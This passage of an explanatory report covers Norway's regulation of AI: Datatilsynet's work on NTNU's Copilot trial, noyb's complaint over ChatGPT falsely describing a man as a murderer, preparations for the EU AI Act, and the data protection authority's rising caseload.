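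NTNU's own findings are useful but limited. Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* as a snapshot from a small group over a short period, not a scientific study. They used Copilot to write as much of the report as they could, and people checked the text. Their first finding was that Copilot works brilliantly when users already know the subject, because they can spot its mistakes. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard with a new caseworker than with an experienced one.

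By 2026 NTNU was offering staff and students two chatbots, Microsoft Copilot and its own GPT NTNU, according to NTNU's *AI tools*. This Copilot is the general chat version, not the fuller assistant in the 2024 trial. E-mail was still a problem two years after that trial. From 19 March 2026, employees could use Copilot only through Teams, because Microsoft was expanding its functions in Outlook and NTNU needed time for new privacy and security assessments, according to the university's *Copilot* page.

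Others have used the project, which gives some support to Laumann's idea of helping many by helping one. Vestland fylkeskommune's *Utdrag fra midtvegsrapport* (2025) records that the county council had close contact with NTNU during its own Copilot project and thanked it for sharing information. But organisations still have work to do, because their files and tasks differ and Datatilsynet insists that each make its own assessment. In Denmark, the state's first full DPIA for Copilot came in December 2025, and the second version, Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), runs to 245 pages. Norway's Datatilsynet has since suggested that universities could share more of the work by coordinating their DPIAs for new digital tools. It made the suggestion in *Skriftlig innspill til Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget*, a submission to a committee on AI in higher education.

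### False murder claims

In March 2025, Noyb filed a complaint with Datatilsynet about ChatGPT's description of a Norwegian man. Unlike the employer in the NTNU project, which could choose whether to switch a tool on, he had no choice about what ChatGPT would produce about him. The chatbot falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

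Four months earlier, Datatilsynet had written in the Copilot report that a false statement about someone is still personal data when a language model has generated it. OpenAI would therefore have difficulty arguing that the accuracy rule does not cover invented stories, but it has more room to argue about what counts as a "reasonable step". ChatGPT carries a general warning that it can make mistakes, which noyb considers insufficient. OpenAI has also connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot stopped giving the false answer, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model. That argument depends on whether a model contains personal data at all, which is disputed.

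No outcome of the complaint is publicly known, and Datatilsynet may not be the authority that decides it. OpenAI has its European headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish authority normally leads cross-border cases against companies based there. Noyb tried to avoid this by directing the complaint at OpenAI's American company, which Noyb said made the relevant decisions. In October 2025, Poul Schmith noted that Irish decisions on OpenAI were still to come.

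## Is Norway ready for the EU AI Act, and do its regulators have the capacity?

Laumann's latest known public appearance was at a Privacy Symposium session on 12 June 2024, one day before the EU signed the AI Act. She has no statement on record about the final law or who should supervise it in Norway. Her comments to the IAPP panel in December 2022 were about a proposal that was negotiated and redrafted for another year and a half.

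Laumann's comments on what a regulator needs, including the secure funding she stressed to Tech Brew, concern only her own small sandbox. The AI Act covers whole sectors of the economy, so its supervisors will need far more money and many more specialists.

### Choosing a supervisor

Under the Act, each country chooses its own authorities. At least one must be a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and one of these must act as the country's contact point for the EU. DFØ (2024) looked at how other European countries were organising the work and weighed four candidates for coordinator in Norway: a new body, Datatilsynet, Digdir and Nkom.

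In March 2025 the government gave the coordinating role to Nkom rather than Datatilsynet, which had run sandbox projects for four years. The government also announced KI Norge ("AI Norway"), a national body for responsible AI within Digdir.

In slides published by Digdir, Nkom says its new job will take it from traditional telecoms regulator to "internet authority". It will carry out inspections, guide businesses and consumers, and coordinate the regulators of individual sectors. The possible problems Nkom lists include recruiting enough AI specialists and setting clear boundaries with other regulators.

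Nkom raised the shortage of specialists again when the government put a draft AI law out for consultation in June 2025. The EU AI Act requires every market surveillance authority to have enough staff with in-depth knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards. Nkom questioned whether many Norwegian regulators could realistically build such teams, and suggested concentrating more of the expertise at Nkom, especially at the start. The proposal would enlarge Nkom's own role, but the problem is real. Norway's data protection authority has 65 employees, including part-time students.

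NAV supported letting the government use regulations to adjust how supervision is organised later. NAV thought it was still unclear how supervision would work, and wanted a deadline for evaluating the arrangement.

Two other bodies were more concerned about independence. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, asked the government to strengthen Nkom's independence and secure its power to go to court. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Consumer Council, wanted both the market surveillance authority and the body that hears appeals to be independent. The law already protects Datatilsynet from instructions from the ministry.

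### What Datatilsynet asked for

The consultation closed at the end of September 2025. MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025) summarises Datatilsynet's response. The authority wanted Norway to adopt the whole Act, including the parts that EEA rules do not cover, so that people in Norway would have the same protection as people in the EU. The EEA Agreement centres on the single market, so people in Norway might otherwise have less protection in areas such as police use of AI.

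Datatilsynet also proposed a national ban on remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their bodily features, typically by matching faces on camera against a database. The Act bans police from doing this live in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. Each country decides whether to allow those exceptions, and Article 5(5) lets countries pass stricter rules.

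Forbrukerrådet wanted Norway to use this freedom for a general ban, aimed especially at commercial use, while the Ombud asked for a ban on live identification only. All three bodies wanted restrictions, but a camera system that searches recorded footage would be illegal under Forbrukerrådet's proposal and might remain legal under the Ombud's.

The authority also asked for clearer rules on jurisdiction, fines, oversight bodies and the sharing of data between regulators. Denmark has covered part of this in legislation. Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* names the Danish data protection authority as one of three competent authorities, alongside the digital agency and the court administration. MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU’s AI Act takes effect* reports that the Finnish data protection watchdog's role grew when national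 legislation took effect on 1 January 2026.

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, may well get supervisory tasks too. The Act requires countries to appoint a data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions, to supervise certain high-risk systems used by the police, border authorities and courts.

According to Computer Weekly, the technology association Abelia wanted Norwegian law to be as close to the EU's as possible, so that its members could sell in the EU without obstacles. TEK Norge, another association, supported the Act in principle if regulators did more to help companies comply than to fine them. Many consultation responses made the same point. Laumann's argument for a sandbox is similar, although she never suggested that guidance should replace enforcement.

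### A bill at least a year late

The government had planned for the AI law to take effect from late summer 2026. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, set a new target of spring 2027 for presenting the bill, a year later than planned.

One reason for the delay is that the EU changed the Act while Norway was preparing to adopt it. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Dansk Industri, the Danish business confederation. The rules for AI in products with their own safety legislation, such as toys and lifts, take effect in August 2028. The EU wanted technical standards and guidance to be ready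 before companies had to comply.

Norway began consulting on these changes on 30 October 2026, by which time Torgeir Micaelsen was the minister. Teige (2026), in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*, writes that the ministry's consultation paper gives another reason for the EU's postponement, which is that arrangements for national supervision were taking longer than expected. Other countries have also struggled to set up their regulators.

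The EEA Agreement is the other obstacle. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU and EEA legislation, still listed the Act as outside the agreement in June 2026. Tung said in August that progress depended partly on negotiations with the EU about adaptations for the EEA countries. The amendments add to that work because the European Union's amending regulation, *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026, German text), is marked as relevant to the EEA. As of early December 2026, Norway has a draft law and a second round of consultation, but no bill before parliament and no announced date for incorporating the Act into the EEA Agreement.

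The delay matters less for high-risk systems because the EU's rules for most of them are still a year away. If parliament passes a bill during 2027, Norway could still start applying them at about the same time as the EU. The gap with the EU is wider for practices it has banned since February 2025, such as social scoring, because Norway has no corresponding AI-specific bans.

Tung answers that the delay does not leave AI unregulated, because privacy, criminal and copyright law already apply to it. Datatilsynet's work on Copilot supports her, since the authority needed only the GDPR to tell NTNU that its assessment was inadequate. But Coll, who heads one of the existing regulators, does not think the current rules are enough, as her complaint about AI glasses the same summer shows.

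### Labels for chatbots and deepfakes

Unlike the GDPR's transparency rules, Article 50 of the AI Act applies even where an organisation uses no personal data. It requires organisations to reveal that a person is dealing with a machine or looking at machine-made content. Despite the postponements elsewhere, the article has applied in the EU since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt stresses. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

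| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interact with a system, such as a chatbot | Provider | Make sure they know it is AI | This is obvious |
| A system generates text, images, sound or video | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it | The system only helps with ordinary editing |
| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to it | Some lawful police uses |
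| Someone publishes a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that it is artificial | Lighter duty for evident art or satire |
| Someone publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI wrote it | A person has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility |

The last exception is broad. A municipality in the EU can publish a notice drafted by Copilot without a label, as long as an employee has checked the text and the municipality takes editorial responsibility. Datatilsynet went further in 2024, when it advised NTNU to label AI-generated content.

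Marking content so that software can read the mark is the most technical of these duties. For instance, a provider can give an image a watermark that a program can detect but viewers don't notice. Dansk Industri notes that the amendments postponed the watermarking requirement until December 2026. The EU has a voluntary code of practice to help companies with marking and labelling, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*, it was not final until 9 July, little more than three weeks before Article 50 took effect.

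Norwegian firms do not have to follow Article 50 in Norway yet, but they must follow it when their systems are for use in the EU. The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU. It also covers foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use their systems' output.

Suppose a firm in Bergen sells the same customer-service chatbot to a shop in Stockholm and a shop in Oslo. The AI Act requires that customers in Stockholm be told they are talking to a machine. It gives customers in Oslo no such right, although the GDPR protects any personal data they type in. The firm will probably include the notice in both versions, because maintaining two products costs more. Many Norwegians may see such notices before Norwegian law requires them. But if the firm leaves the notice out in Oslo, no Norwegian regulator can penalise it under the Act. In the EU, fines for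 this breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Article 50 would not have resolved the "black box" question that companies asked Laumann's authority. Customers can learn from a label that a chatbot wrote an answer, but not why it gave that answer. The Act's more detailed requirements for documentation and for understandable output apply to high-risk systems, whose rules the EU has just postponed.

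### A second sandbox

The Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox. Norway plans to put its sandbox in KI Norge, with Digdir, Nkom and Datatilsynet running it jointly. Datatilsynet reports that the agencies set up a working group and drew up a plan for the sandbox during 2025. They also began working out which agency should give guidance on which topics.

The AI Act will give sandbox participants firmer protection than the statement of intent that Datatilsynet offers in the sandbox Laumann built. If participants keep to the agreed plan and follow the authorities' guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine them for breaking the Act. Participants remain liable for any harm they cause to others, and the authorities can stop a test that proves too dangerous.

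The protection also covers other laws if the regulator responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance. Datatilsynet's involvement in a project could therefore determine whether the participant is also protected from GDPR fines. This provides some of the relief from GDPR liability that DigitalEurope's Alberto Di Felice wanted in 2022, but it does not make unlawful processing lawful.

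Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop a system that serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, energy, transport or public administration. They must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment, make sure the work does not affect decisions about the people concerned, and delete the data afterwards.

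NAV lacked a legal basis for training its sick-leave model. Article 59 might have let it train the model inside the sandbox, if the authorities had accepted that the project served the public interest and had adequate safeguards. That permission would have ended with the project, so NAV would still have needed an ordinary legal basis to retrain the model on new data later.

Both advantages make more work for the regulators. Officials must check that participants keep to the plan, because the protection from fines depends on it, and monitor how participants handle data they would not normally be allowed to use. Datatilsynet's existing sandbox continues alongside the new one, and the authority has changed its procedures so it can admit projects throughout the year and publish findings faster.

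### More complaints, fewer hours

Datatilsynet's annual figures show how much its workload had grown before any tasks under the AI Act arrived:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints from individuals | 597 | 591 | 902 | 1,848 |
| New cases of all kinds | 3,519 | 4,204 | 4,736 | 5,532 |
| Employees at year's end | 68 | 68 | 69 | 65 |
| Full-time equivalents | 60.7 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 57.2 |
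| Allocation, NOK million | 71.0 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Corrective measures and sanctions | 54 | 42 | 44 | 36 |

Complaints from individuals rose by 105 per cent in 2025. The number of complaints per full-time equivalent rose from about ten in 2022 to 32 in 2025. The allocation grew by 23 per cent over the same period, but salary costs per full-time equivalent grew by 28 per cent, so the extra money did not pay for more working hours.

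AI accounts for part of the increase. Datatilsynet counted four complaints written wholly or partly with AI in May 2024 and 54 in May 2025, about a third of the average monthly total for that year. By December 2025 the share was nearly half. These complaints tend to cite many legal provisions, some irrelevant, and describe events so vaguely that caseworkers have trouble finding out what happened. One employee said the work felt like helping a machine instead of a human being.

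The authority had also introduced an online complaint form, which may have made people more willing to complain. But cases have also grown strongly at its Swedish and Danish counterparts, where such a form does not account for the increase.

Even so, Datatilsynet made 667 decisions in 2025, up from 384, and its average processing time fell. It used more templates, brought in students to help with casework, and sorted complaints by difficulty. In 463 cases, about twice as many as the year before, it only wrote to remind the organisation of its duties. Many disputes end after such a letter, particularly those about accessing or deleting data.

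Datatilsynet achieved this speed partly by doing less enforcement. It writes that it deliberately avoided corrective measures and sanctions where it could, because they take longer. Only one of its 55 inspections in 2025 was in the private sector, and it would have liked to do more there. Datatilsynet was therefore unlikely to inspect Norwegian companies that develop or sell AI.

Appeals are another bottleneck. In 2025, Datatilsynet sent 91 cases to the Privacy Appeals Board (Personvernnemnda), almost twice as many as in 2024, while the board decided 22. A company that challenges a decision on its use of AI may have to wait a long time to learn what the law requires.

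In its 2024 evaluation, DFØ saw a need to strengthen Datatilsynet but also wanted it to become more efficient. Datatilsynet replies that it has begun to do so and that efficiency alone will not be enough. But it used only 93 per cent of its funds in 2025, down from 96 per cent in 2022, which complicates the case for more money. Staff turnover and long vacancies reduced its working hours that year and probably explain much of the unspent money. A larger budget would help only if Datatilsynet could fill the posts, and Nkom will be looking for some of the same specialists.

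In its AI strategy, Datatilsynet aims to be a competent and focused regulator in the field. But in its 2025 report, it warns that if AI-written complaints keep increasing, they could take up all the time of its lawyers and technologists. It would need the same staff for the joint sandbox and any supervision under the AI Act.
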